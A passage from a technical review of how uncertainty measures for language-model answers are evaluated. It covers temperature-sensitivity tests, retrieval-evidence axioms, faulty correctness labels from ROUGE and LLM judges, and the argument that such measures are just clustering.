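| 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0 | 17 | 5 | 18 | 15 | 30 |
| 0.7, 1.0 and 1.4 | 17 | 5 | 20 | 28 | 47 |
| All four | 4 | 4 | 13 | 10 | 19 |

Inv-Entropy, which compares the answers to ten wordings of a question, rose on 93% of the questions over the widest pair, while semantic entropy rose on 26%. On the other four datasets, Inv-Entropy rose on between 76% and 94% of the questions over the same pair. Semantic entropy rose on between 28% and 42% of the questions in three of those datasets and on 78% of the arithmetic problems in GSM8K.

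Small temperature increases are much harder to detect. When the temperature rose from 0.3 to 0.7, Inv-Entropy did no better on TriviaQA than a random order would, and on SciQ it rose on only 47% of the questions. Inv-Entropy was not always the best measure, although Song and colleagues describe its TSU as the best across all datasets and temperature settings. On GSM8K, for example, LUQ rose at every step on 37% of the questions and Inv-Entropy on 31%.

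Kernel language entropy rose on only 1% of the TriviaQA questions over the widest temperature pair. Its AUROC in the same paper was also far below 0.5, so the low TSU is further evidence that the sign was reversed. With the sign corrected, its TSU could be as high as 99%, above Inv-Entropy's. TSU is a useful basic check here because it would have revealed the problem without labels.

The best evidence for TSU is that it agrees fairly well with AUROC. The paper lists eleven measures, four of them from Song and colleagues' own framework. Ranking all eleven by TSU over the widest pair gives nearly the same order as ranking by mean AUROC over the four temperatures, with Spearman correlations of 0.85 on TriviaQA and 0.95 on SciQ. (The caption of the SciQ temperature results names TriviaQA, but the values match the paper's other SciQ results.) These results all come from one older model. The agreement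 also disappears when we compare datasets instead of measures. Semantic entropy's TSU was three times as high on GSM8K as on TriviaQA, while its AUROC in the main comparison was almost the same on both.

### Why a good measure can fail

TSU counts a tie as a failure, which puts measures with few possible values at a disadvantage. If all ten answers agree at both temperatures, for example, discrete semantic entropy is zero both times. Such ties probably explain why semantic entropy scored so far below the 50% chance level, since a higher temperature seems unlikely to make answers agree more on most questions. Song and colleagues treat the ties as a real weakness, because a measure with only a few values can't register small changes in uncertainty.

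But a measure can avoid ties without detecting any change in uncertainty. Suppose its scores rise on 25% of questions, fall on 5% and stay the same on 70%. Its TSU is 25%. If we add a tiny random number to every score, about half of the ties become rises, and the TSU goes up to about 60%. The AUROC stays the same on average because it already counts a tie as half a success. When only two temperatures are compared, counting ties this way in TSU would remove the disadvantage for measures that produce them.

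A score that returned only the temperature would have a TSU of 100% and an AUROC of 0.5 at every temperature. Adding 100 times the temperature to any ordinary measure would also give it a TSU of 100%, without changing how it ranks questions at each temperature. A high TSU therefore can't show that a measure distinguishes between questions.

There are also questions on which uncertainty should stay the same as temperature rises. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) had Qwen3 models attempt reasoning problems up to 1,024 times at each of twelve temperatures between 0.1 and 1.2. The models solved easy problems with high probability at every temperature. In the plotted example, the average entropy of the next-token probabilities still rose with temperature, because a higher temperature leads the model to less likely wordings. A measure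 of uncertainty about the final answer should stay close to zero for such a problem at every temperature, but TSU would count that as a failure.

### Token entropy rises, but entropy over meanings may fall

For a single choice among tokens, the assumption behind TSU is mathematically sound. The network gives each token a number z, called a logit, and the software makes the token's probability proportional to e^(z/T). The entropy H of the choice then changes with temperature at the rate

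dH/dT = Var(z) / T³

where Var(z) is the variance of the logits, weighted by the current probabilities. A variance can't be negative, so the entropy never falls as the temperature rises.

Entropy over meanings has no such guarantee. Suppose a model can answer a question with any of 100 tokens, where one means A and the other 99 all mean B. The token for A has a logit ln 99 higher than each of the others, so at T = 1 it is 99 times as probable as any one of them, and A and B each have probability 0.5.

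| Temperature | Probability of A | Token entropy | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.99 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 4.48 | 0.31 |

Semantic entropy falls by more than half between T = 1 and T = 2, because at T = 2 the model answers B about nine times in ten. The measure is working correctly, since the answers agree more, but TSU counts the question as a failure. A measure that treated every wording as a separate answer would pass, so TSU can reward the sensitivity to wording that semantic entropy was meant to remove.

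In longer answers, even the entropy over complete strings can fall as temperature rises. For example, suppose a model has two possible first words, one with 1,000 equally likely continuations and the other with only one. If doubling the temperature lowers the probability of the word with 1,000 continuations from 0.90 to 0.75, the entropy over complete answers drops from 6.54 to 5.74. It isn't clear how often real models behave in either of these ways.

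### Stable performance across temperatures

Chen and colleagues object that researchers tune a measure's settings and report only its best result, which they compare to p-hacking (trying analyses until one looks significant). They want researchers to compute AUROC over the whole plausible range of a setting and report the area under the stability curve (AUSC). This approach looks like the opposite of TSU. If the setting is temperature, the curve for any measure that compares samples should start near 0.5, because all the samples are the same at temperatures close to zero.

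The table below gives rough areas for TriviaQA, calculated from the results of Song and colleagues. Each figure is the area under straight lines joining the AUROCs at the four temperatures, divided by the width of the temperature range, so it is an average AUROC. The last row shows another measure from the Inv-Entropy framework, which uses the Wasserstein distance between a probability distribution over the prompts and one over the answers.

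| Measure | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC | AUSC, 0.3 to 1.4 | TSU, 0.3 and 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.579 | 0.732 | 0.68 | 26% |
| Average dissimilarity | 0.688 | 0.794 | 0.74 | 49% |
| LUQ | 0.637 | 0.817 | 0.73 | 52% |
| Inv-Entropy | 0.795 | 0.870 | 0.82 | 93% |
| Wasserstein measure | 0.816 | 0.829 | 0.82 | 64% |

TSU requires the scores to rise with temperature, and AUSC requires them to keep ranking the questions well. A measure can meet both of these requirements. If every score rises by 0.2 and the labels stay the same, the TSU is 100% and the AUROC doesn't change. In the table, Inv-Entropy does well on both.

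Chen and colleagues go further and ask for the measure itself to be invariant across the model's normal operating range, so that it reflects the model's knowledge and not the way the software samples. They cite the Inv-Entropy paper in support, but this demand conflicts with that paper, which rewards measures for changing with temperature. A perfectly invariant measure would have a TSU of zero. Which demand is right depends on what the score is for. Someone who receives one answer sampled at temperature 1.4 needs to know the risk in that answer, including any risk that the high temperature adds. A researcher studying what the model knows would prefer a score that doesn't depend on the sampling.

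AUSC still requires correctness labels, because every point on its curve is an AUROC, which is calculated from those labels. Its name is misleading, since the area measures average performance and not stability. A measure with a constant AUROC of 0.75 has the same area as one whose AUROC climbs steadily from 0.60 to 0.90. Reporting the lowest point of the curve as well would distinguish them.

Published results disagree on whether semantic entropy works better at low or high temperatures. Song and colleagues found that its AUROC on TriviaQA rose with every increase in temperature. Lamb and colleagues report the opposite for Qwen2.5-7B, with an AUROC of 0.833 at temperature 0.5 and 0.755 at 1.0. However, their calibration results suggest that these two temperature labels may be swapped, in which case the papers agree. The number of samples seems to matter less. Lamb and colleagues found that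 AUROC for Llama on Natural Questions changed little between 5 and 25 samples per question, though calibration improved up to about ten.

Chen and colleagues argue that engineers should tune the threshold for rejecting answers rather than the sampling settings, because the best sampling settings are often unknown in practice or fixed by other requirements. This is too strict where suitable training data exist. Lamb and colleagues chose their temperature on questions separate from the test set, so they did not simply pick the best test result. For Qwen on SQuAD, semantic entropy's AUROC was 0.707 at the tuned temperature, compared with 0.653 and 0.590 at the two fixed settings. Averaging over all temperatures would hide that gain.

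### Adding a document

Temperature changes how the software samples, but it gives the model no new information. A more meaningful test is to add evidence and check whether the uncertainty moves in the right direction. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) does this for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches for relevant documents and adds them to the question. It sets out five conditions, called axioms. The table also gives the share of PopQA questions on which two measures met each of the first four, using Llama 2 7B Chat and documents from a standard search system.

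| Answer after adding the document | What the document does | Uncertainty should | Semantic entropy | Eigenvalue score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Supports it | Fall | 72% | 55% |
| Same | Contradicts it | Rise | 32% | 7% |
| Different | Contradicts the old answer, supports the new one | Fall | 94% | 93% |
| Different | Supports the old answer, contradicts the new one | Rise | 29% | 21% |
| Same | Has nothing to do with the question | Stay about the same | – | – |

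Both measures tended to fall whatever the document contained, so they did well when they should have fallen and badly when they should have risen. Ties may explain some of the failures in the first row, because an eigenvalue score already at its minimum of 1 can't fall further.

Soudani and colleagues check the conditions in two ways, which gave similar results. One compares the model's answers with reference answers. The other uses the document in place of reference answers, with an entailment model to decide whether the document contradicts an answer. This second check still assumes that the documents are true, and a search may return false ones. The conditions for changed answers also depend on correctness, because Soudani and colleagues derive them from the premise that a false answer should always get a higher uncertainty than a true one.

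A measure can fail the second condition even when it works as intended. Suppose a model gives a wrong birth year in six samples out of ten, then reads a document with the correct year and gives the same wrong year in nine out of ten. The samples agree more than before, so an uncertainty measure based on agreement should fall. The model has handled the evidence badly, but a user who wants a warning about errors will still count the drop against the measure.

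When Soudani and colleagues added an irrelevant document to PopQA questions, the average eigenvalue score dropped surprisingly far, from 4.25 to 2.28 for Llama 2 and from 4.18 to 1.08 for Mistral 7B. A relevant document lowered Mistral 7B's score by the same amount. Soudani and colleagues conclude that the measures do not account for a document's relevance.

The results for the fifth condition suggest a narrower explanation for Llama 2. When an irrelevant document didn't change the answer, the eigenvalue score barely changed on PopQA (from 2.27 to 2.22) and rose slightly on the other two datasets. Nearly all of the overall drop must therefore come from questions where the answer changed, which none of the five conditions covers. For instance, a model that had given several guesses might start repeating a name from the document, or it might reply that the document doesn't contain the answer,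 which would deserve a low score.

Soudani and colleagues also use their conditions to correct existing measures. They multiply the uncertainty by a factor that depends mainly on how well the document supports the new answer, as judged by the fact-checking model MiniCheck. With their settings, the factor ranges from 0.2 for an unchanged answer with full support to 1.2 for a changed answer with none. On PopQA, this raised semantic entropy's AUROC from 0.638 to 0.725. They take such gains as evidence that the conditions are valid, since measures that met more of them also detected more errors. But the share of PopQA questions that met the second condition stayed at 32%, and on NQ-open that share fell slightly while the AUROC rose from 0.675 to 0.759. A simpler explanation is that a fact-checking model with access to a relevant document can detect wrong answers well.

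Newer models don't always become more confident when given supporting evidence. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) tested Gemma 3, Llama 4 and Qwen3 models on questions that they answered correctly both with and without relevant documents. The documents should have raised the average log probability per token. They clearly did so for all three models on TriviaQA and StrategyQA, but for only one on PopQA and none on Natural Questions, where two models became less confident. A measure that uses these probabilities would fail the first condition on such questions, even though the model's answers were correct and the documents supported them.

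### Stable under rewording, responsive to evidence

In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, Dixon (2026) requires that uncertainty stay the same when only the presentation changes and move when the evidence changes. Both properties are necessary because a measure that never changed would pass any stability test, while one that changed at random would seem responsive. Dixon tested for both properties on simulated cases with three possible states, for which the correct probabilities were known. Dixon gave the evidence to two small GPT-4 models and converted the probabilities of their possible replies into probabilities for the three states.

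| Change to the prompt | Result for the two models |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Stayed within a preset margin in 94% and 100% of cases |
| Evidence placed before the definitions | Stayed within the margin in 71% and 81% |
| Contradictory evidence | Moved in the correct direction in 96% and 100% |

Removing evidence also made the estimated probabilities clearly less accurate, as it should. The weakness was that reordering the prompt often changed the result, even though the order carries no information. The samples were small, with 24 cases for the changes in presentation and 12 for the contradictory evidence, each run twice.

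These results are for the converted probabilities, and Dixon needed 240 cases with known probabilities to fit the conversion for each model. The correlation between the entropy of the models' replies and the entropy of the correct probabilities was almost exactly zero without the conversion and 0.74 after it. The test therefore doesn't need right-or-wrong labels, but it does need the correct degree of uncertainty for each case, which is harder to obtain.

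*Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a check that needs no correctness labels. It compares the entropy of a model's predictions with how much the predictions change under small edits to the input. If used to choose between uncertainty measures, this check would favour those, such as SPUQ, that already measure sensitivity to wording. Like them, it would miss a false answer that stays the same after every edit.

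## How faulty correctness labels change the ranking of measures

When a model guesses a date correctly, the label "right" is accurate but doesn't show that the model was uncertain. Better labelling can't fix this, so it is an objection to judging measures by correctness at all. But a labelling program can also mark a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right, and better labelling could fix those mistakes. If they cause most of the trouble with correctness-based tests, the labels should be improved and the tests kept.

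Few researchers check their correctness labels. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation from the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing. Of these, 61 used a program to label answers as right or wrong, and only 14 of those 61 compared the labels with human judgement. The most common methods were LLM judges (26 papers) and word overlap (19).

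### How a program marks an answer

For ROUGE-L, precision is the length of the longest shared word sequence divided by the number of words in the answer, and recall is the same length divided by the number of words in the reference. The usual score, F1, combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An answer counts as right if its F1 passes a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of how this fails. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied with a twelve-word sentence that ended in the correct year, 1813. The reference is just "1813", so precision is 1/12, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.15. In another example, the model's answer was "23 episodes" and the reference is "24 episodes", so F1 is 0.5. A threshold of 0.3 marks the correct answer wrong and the false answer right. No threshold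 labels both correctly, because the false answer has the higher score.

If the reference is a single word, an answer of n words that includes it scores 2/(n + 1), so at a threshold of 0.3 every correct answer of six or more words is marked wrong. Ielanskyi and colleagues found another fault in widely used software for two related scores, ROUGE-2 and BLEU. The software returns zero if either text has fewer than two words (for ROUGE-2) or four (for BLEU), so even an exact copy of a one-word reference is marked wrong.

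Learned similarity scores include BERTScore, which matches each token with the most similar token in the other text, and Sentence-BERT, a sentence encoder. These scores can be high for a paraphrase, but also for an answer that changes a fact, such as one that names Wallace instead of Darwin. Hoche and colleagues tested an encoder that gave pairs with this kind of change an average similarity of 0.91, so a threshold of 0.9 would label a false answer with that score as correct.

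An LLM judge receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. Hoche and colleagues stress that their judge never decides for itself whether an answer is correct. This keeps the task simple, but a faulty reference then produces a faulty label. For example, one TriviaQA question asks what kodkods, margays, oncillas and caracals are. Its only reference answer is "(Wild) at", presumably a garbled "wild cat", so a judge that strictly follows its instructions should reject the correct answer "wild cats".

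*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods with human judgement. Four people marked each of 450 answers that Qwen2.5-7B had written to questions from three datasets. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The ranges cover the four annotators, whose agreement with each other was between 0.83 and 0.86.

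| Correctness function | Threshold | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, F1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L, F1 | 0.3 | 0.20–0.21 |
| ROUGE-L, F1 | 0.1 | 0.45–0.47 |
| ROUGE-L, recall only | 1.0 | 0.71–0.75 |
| BERTScore | 0.8 | 0.13–0.16 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.9 | 0 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.4 | 0.47–0.50 |
| AlignScore | 0.5 | 0.82–0.87 |
| LLM judge (Qwen2.5-72B) | none | 0.80–0.85 |

AlignScore is a smaller model trained to check whether one text supports another. Both AlignScore and the LLM judge agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. ROUGE-L recall also did fairly well because it ignores the length of the answer, but a model could raise its score by listing several guesses.

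The best ROUGE-L threshold depended on the dataset. On TriviaQA, raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered the agreement from above 0.4 to below 0.1. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the same change raised the agreement from about 0.1 to about 0.4. A threshold that worked in one paper may therefore not work in another that uses different datasets.

### Random errors keep the order, systematic errors can change it

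Faulty labels don't necessarily spoil a comparison. Ielanskyi and colleagues first consider labels that flip at random with probability p, whatever the question. If A is the measure's true AUROC, a pair of answers with different labels falls into one of three cases:

- Both labels are true, with probability (1 − p)². The measure orders the pair correctly with probability A.
- One label is false, with probability 2p(1 − p). The two answers are then both right or both wrong, so the order is a coin toss.
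- Both labels are false, with probability p². The order matches the labels with probability 1 − A.

The expected score is therefore

A(1 − p)² + p(1 − p) + (1 − A)p² = A(1 − 2p) + p

If 10% of the labels are flipped at random, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74, and one of 0.70 becomes 0.66. Every measure's AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same, at least when the test set has enough questions.

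The formula assumes equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If a model gets 90% of the questions right and 10% of the labels flip, half of the answers labelled wrong are actually right, and an AUROC of 0.80 falls to 0.65. Santilli and colleagues derive a more general formula for unequal numbers. The ranking of measures stays the same in this case too, provided the labels are better than chance.

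Systematic labelling errors are more serious than random ones. Suppose a model gives 50 right and 50 wrong answers, and the labelling program marks the ten longest right answers wrong. Measure A ignores length and has a true AUROC of 0.80. Measure B has a true AUROC of 0.75, but it gives the ten long right answers higher uncertainty than all the other right answers and 65% of the wrong ones. With the faulty labels, A's AUROC falls to about 0.75 and B's rises to about 0.88, so B appears to be the better measure.

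With the faulty labels, A's score falls to 0.75 because A can't separate the ten mislabelled answers from the other correct ones. B's score rises to 0.88 because the high uncertainty it gives those ten answers now counts as a success. Only 10% of the labels are wrong, as in the earlier example of random flips, but B now scores well above A even though it is the worse measure.

Ielanskyi and colleagues show that the damage from false labels depends on how many answers have them and how differently a measure ranks those answers and the rest. According to Santilli and colleagues, labelling errors that are independent of a measure's scores only pull its AUROC towards 0.5. If the errors and the scores are correlated because they share a cause, the errors can raise one measure's AUROC and lower another's.

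### Answer length as a shared bias

Santilli and colleagues found that answer length is one such cause. They tested eight uncertainty measures on four models and four datasets, changing only the correctness function. Longer answers were more likely to be marked wrong by ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3, with a rank correlation of −0.6, while the LLM judge's labels did not correlate with length.

Many uncertainty measures also depend on length. Negative sequence probability, which ranks greedy answers exactly as G-NLL does, had the strongest correlation with length, at about 0.9 in absolute value. For semantic entropy, the correlation was at most 0.3.

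Biased labels can affect a detector's training as well as its evaluation. A probe trained on ROUGE labels apparently learned to recognise long answers. Its output had a correlation of 0.7 with answer length, in absolute value, while the output of a probe trained on the LLM judge's labels had none.

Answer length was a competitive uncertainty measure when labels came from word overlap or learned similarity, but it ranked last when they came from AlignScore or the LLM judge. The three labelling functions closest to human judgement also produced more consistent rankings of the measures than the other functions. This suggests that much of the earlier disagreement came from bad labels rather than from testing against correctness.

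Janiak and colleagues found large effects when they replaced ROUGE with GPT-4o-mini as the judge of correctness. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on questions from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD, without SQuAD's accompanying passages. The table gives the AUROC of five measures for Mistral on NQ-Open. Eigenscore and effective rank measure how spread out the model's hidden states are.

| Measure | ROUGE-L labels | LLM judge's labels |
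|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| Effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Among the nine measures in this test, answer length fell from first place to sixth, and semantic entropy rose from sixth to first. Of the established detectors, perplexity had the largest drop in score. Janiak and colleagues report a drop of 45.9%, but they divide the difference by the lower score. Dividing by the original score of 0.852 gives 31.5%.

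ROUGE marked only 7.8% of Mistral's answers correct in this test, while the judge accepted 39.0%. The prompt asked for the briefest possible answer, but Mistral often wrote more. Adding five examples of short answers to the prompt narrowed the gap, to 20.9% under ROUGE and 35.8% under the judge. For Llama, the examples nearly eliminated the difference between perplexity's mean AUROC under ROUGE (0.783) and under the judge (0.784). Labels based on word overlap therefore do less harm when the answers have the same form as the references.

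Janiak and colleagues confirmed that length matters by repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers. The repetition added no information, but an AUROC based on ROUGE labels rose from 0.852 to 0.964 on NQ-Open.

Their case for the LLM judge rests on a human study of 200 Mistral answers to NQ-Open questions. Three annotators marked each answer, with a kappa of 0.80 between them. The judge and ROUGE each caught 95.7% of the hallucinations. But 74% of the answers that the judge flagged were hallucinations, compared with only 40% of those that ROUGE flagged. (One passage in the paper credits ROUGE with high precision and blames it for missing hallucinations, which contradicts these results.)

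We can't tell from the study how often ROUGE fails on ordinary answers, because Janiak and colleagues deliberately picked cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed. They say in their appendix that the whole sample consists of such cases, but that can't be right. If the two always disagreed, only one of them would detect each hallucination, so their detection rates would add up to 100% and couldn't both be 95.7%.

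Length remained a useful signal even with the judge's labels. With five examples in the prompt, the average length of Mistral's sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.713, ahead of Eigenscore at 0.694 and close to semantic entropy at 0.732. Without the examples, length fell further behind semantic entropy, at 0.645 against 0.712. Length therefore rivals some complex detectors, but on average it didn't beat semantic entropy for either model.

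This result seems to conflict with the tests by Santilli and colleagues, where length ranked last. One possible reason is that the prompts differed. Santilli and colleagues asked for a full sentence. Janiak and colleagues asked for the briefest possible answer, so extra words may have been a sign that the model had difficulty answering. Janiak and colleagues also counted refusals as hallucinations, and a refusal such as "I don't have enough information" is longer than most trivia answers.

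### Choosing the label that flatters a measure

If the labels can change the ranking, a researcher can make a measure look better by choosing a correctness function that favours it. Ielanskyi and colleagues tried this with fourteen measures on question-answering datasets. They counted how often each measure ranked in the top three, first with results averaged over several LLM judges and then with the correctness function that favoured it most.

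| Measure | Average over judges | Most favourable function |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.125 | 0.444 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Length of the answer | 0.312 | 0.562 |
| G-NLL | 0.375 | 0.688 |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 0.562 | 0.667 |

When scored against a favourable label, answer length ranked in the top three as often as length-normalised semantic entropy did when scored against the averaged judges. The two columns may not cover exactly the same experiments, since the values in the first column are consistent with 16 cases and some in the second with 18. Such a mismatch would be much too small to explain the gains for perplexity and G-NLL.

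Published papers use different correctness functions and thresholds, so researchers can favor a new measure without cheating, simply by keeping the setting in which it works. Chen and colleagues also found that changing the correctness threshold made the ranking of measures unstable. They regard LLM judges as another heuristic for assessing correctness.

Ilia and Aziz tested how well a correctness function has to perform before its ranking of uncertainty measures can be trusted. They collected human labels for four models' answers to 100 TriviaQA questions and 200 AmbigQA questions, then ranked seven measures using the human labels and using labels from automatic correctness functions. The best measures usually lost the most AUROC when automatic labels replaced human ones. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.92 with human labels. It lost 0.11 on average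 with "good" correctness functions, meaning those with an F1 above 0.7 against the human labels. The worst measure started at 0.69 and lost 0.07.

Random errors explain part of this pattern, because they lower a high AUROC more than a low one, but they can't explain the changes in ranking. Stated confidence fell from first place to an average rank of 2.3 under the good functions and 4.3 under the mediocre ones. Even functions with an F1 between 0.8 and 0.9 differed noticeably in how well they reproduced the human-based ranking. Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend testing a judge within the uncertainty comparison itself, with the same models and measures, as well as on how often it marks answers correctly.

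### Averaging over judges and using exact answers

Ielanskyi and colleagues propose several repairs, the simplest of which is to label the answers with several LLM judges, compute an AUROC from each judge's labels, and average the results. Their judges came from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families and used two prompts and different temperatures. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a measure's AUROC reached 0.04, which is as large as many of the published differences between measures. Using four judges halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten helped little more. All the judging cost about $40.

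The halving is weaker evidence than it seems. Ielanskyi and colleagues estimated it by drawing repeatedly from the same fourteen sets of results, and the average of four such draws always has half the standard deviation of a single draw. The calculation shows how much the choice of judge matters, but it can't reveal an error common to all fourteen sets.

A more thorough fix is to use tasks where a program can check the answer exactly, without a judge. Two examples are BigCodeBench, a set of Python problems with tests that the code must pass, and COLLIE, which asks for text that meets stated constraints. On COLLIE, labels from most LLM judges produced quite a different ranking of the uncertainty measures than the exact labels did, because a text can satisfy every constraint without resembling the reference. Only the largest judges did better, and only with a prompt that treated the reference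 as an example.

Tasks with exact labels, such as code, avoid the labelling problem but change what the test measures. Eigenscore and G-NLL did well on code, but neither led on question answering. Ielanskyi and colleagues conclude that no measure is best for every type of task. A ranking based on code is therefore weak evidence about which measure will detect factual errors such as a false birth year.

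### Unusual and damaged inputs

Two of the proposed tests need no correctness labels. The first is out-of-distribution detection, which checks whether a measure rises on inputs unlike those the model can be expected to handle. Such inputs are hard to find for a model trained on much of the internet, so Ielanskyi and colleagues used questions that people wrote to be unanswerable. Some came from SQuADv2, where the accompanying passage doesn't contain the answer, and others from Known-Unknowns, whose questions have no settled answer. The AUROC is the chance that an unanswerable question gets a higher uncertainty score than an ordinary one.

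This test still needs someone to label the questions as answerable or not, which is easier than marking every model's answers. But a model that recognises that a question is unanswerable may reply every time that the passage doesn't contain the answer. Its semantic entropy should then be close to zero, and the measure would score worse on this test even though the model responded correctly.

The second test is perturbation detection. The program moves a growing share of the words in a passage to random positions and asks the model the same question each time. For each question, it computes the rank correlation between the share of displaced words and the uncertainty score, then averages these correlations over all the questions. Like TSU, this test rewards a measure for rising when the experimenter increases a setting. Unlike raising the temperature in TSU, though, shuffling the words destroys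 information that the model needs.

Ielanskyi and colleagues require only that uncertainty not fall when the input gets worse, but a correlation is higher when uncertainty rises. If a model can still find the right name in a lightly shuffled passage, an uncertainty score that stays the same meets the requirement but does not raise the correlation.

The results of this test also differed from those of all the others. Length normalisation improved perplexity and semantic entropy, though it hurt them in nearly every other setting, and answer length was a very strong detector. A developer who relied on this test alone might choose a measure that mainly responds to length, the same bias that made ROUGE labels misleading.

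### One rating for many experiments

To summarise all these results, Ielanskyi and colleagues borrowed the Elo system from chess. Each combination of model and dataset is a game between two measures, and the one with the better test result wins. All measures start at 1,000 points. The winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was unexpected. After 100,000 randomly chosen games, the ratings settle. The expected chance that measure a beats measure b is

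1 / (1 + 10^((R_b − R_a)/400))

where R_a and R_b are their ratings. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the games, and a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one.

Elo ratings can compare measures tested on different, partly overlapping sets of tasks, and they make it harder for researchers to highlight only the favourable rows of a large table. They can also combine tests with and without correctness labels. But a win by 0.001 counts as much as a win by 0.1, and any bias in the underlying results carries over into the ratings.

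### When all the judges make the same mistake

Averaging judges' labels helps only when the judges make different mistakes. If three judges each mislabel 10% of answers independently, their majority vote is wrong on 2.8%. If they all mislabel the same answers, the vote is still wrong on 10%. Real judges probably fall between these cases, since they learn from similar text and receive the same reference answers.

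Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, warn that a panel's majority label for a particular item can be wrong even when nearly all the judges agree. They estimate this risk for each item without using correct labels, by combining the panel's uncertainty with other signals, including how much its decisions change under small edits. On five benchmarks, this method was better than others at finding wrong labels on which the judges largely agreed.

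A judge can also share a bias with the measure under test. Santilli and colleagues warn against using the same language model to judge answers and to measure uncertainty, because its judging errors may then correlate with its uncertainty scores. In the Inv-Entropy experiments, GPT-3.5-Turbo graded its own answers. Reference answers limit this risk, as does the low error rate of LLM judges on short answers. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026), a manual check of 100 model outputs found only one mistake by the judge, on a longer paraphrased answer.

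Hoche and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B to label their training data and Llama-3.1-70B to label their test data, which they say rules out any dependence between the two sets of labels. Using different judges prevents errors that only one judge makes from appearing in both sets, but errors that both judges make can still appear in both.

Comparing judges with people doesn't necessarily expose a faulty reference either. Santilli and colleagues told their annotators to ignore their own knowledge and decide only whether an answer matched the reference. An annotator who followed these instructions would also have had to reject "wild cats". To find such errors, someone has to check the references. Ielanskyi and colleagues did this for the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most, and found obvious faults in most of them. But choosing questions by disagreement misses faulty references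 that all the judges accept.

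## When the model agrees with itself and is wrong

Better references and better judges can correct a false label, but they can't help a measure that compares samples detect an error the samples share. Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault in the measure. How much it matters depends on how often a model's samples agree on a false answer.

### The clustering argument

Chen and colleagues argue that most uncertainty measures for language models are just unsupervised clustering. A clustering algorithm sorts data into groups without any labels. Statisticians can calculate how tight and well separated the groups are, but that doesn't tell them whether the groups correspond to anything real. In the same way, Chen and colleagues say, the measures capture how consistent a model's answers are and not whether they are true. They make the case separately for three families:

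- Semantic entropy clusters openly, with the entailment model deciding which answers belong together.
- The eigenvalue score clusters implicitly, since it uses the same matrix as spectral clustering, a standard method.
- P(True) is supposed to cluster the model's hidden states. Asking the model whether its answer is true, on this account, tests whether the answer falls in a region of high confidence. As evidence, Chen and colleagues plot the hidden states of Qwen2.5-32B on the science questions of QASC. Answers with a high P(True) form a dense group apart from the rest.

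The first two descriptions are accurate, but the third is weak. A network computes the probability of "True" from its hidden states, so states that lead to a high probability should lie apart from states that lead to a low one. The plot could look much the same if P(True) were always correct.

Chen and colleagues say their argument does not apply to three kinds of method: scores based on token probabilities, ensembles of separately trained models, and classifiers trained on correctness labels. They dismiss token-probability scores because these did poorly on free-form answers in the 2023 paper on semantic entropy. That reason is dated, because perplexity, which is one such score, beat semantic entropy on all four models in the question-answering tests of *OpenHalDet*. Chen and colleagues consider ensembles too expensive for most users, and they favour the classifiers.

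The small overlap between semantic entropy and P(True) mentioned earlier comes from a wider comparison of which questions each measure rates as most uncertain. The table gives the Jaccard similarity between these sets of questions for each pair of measures, again for Qwen2.5-32B on QASC. The last row gives the approximate value for two sets drawn at random.

| Measures compared | Top 10% | Top 20% | Top 30% |
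|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy and eigenvalue score | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Semantic entropy and P(True) | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Eigenvalue score and P(True) | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Two random groups | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

If each group has 100 questions, a similarity of 0.08 means that the groups share 15 questions, and 0.22 means that they share 37. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the measures differ fundamentally in what they count as uncertain. But the result fits badly with their claim that the measures are all versions of one thing. Semantic entropy and the eigenvalue score both compare sampled answers, yet the eigenvalue score agrees less with semantic entropy than with P(True).

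Low overlap between the answers that two measures flag isn't a failure in itself. Suppose a model gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong. Two measures could each rank 100 wrong answers as the most uncertain, with none in common. A user who rejected those 100 answers would do equally well with either measure.

### Belief and truth

Chen and colleagues consider the defence, mentioned earlier, that a measure should reflect what a model believes. Under the strict Bayesian version of this defence, a coherent but false belief learned from biased training data should be fixed in the training, not in the measure. Chen and colleagues reply that a measure that assigns high confidence to such a belief is an "accomplice to the error".

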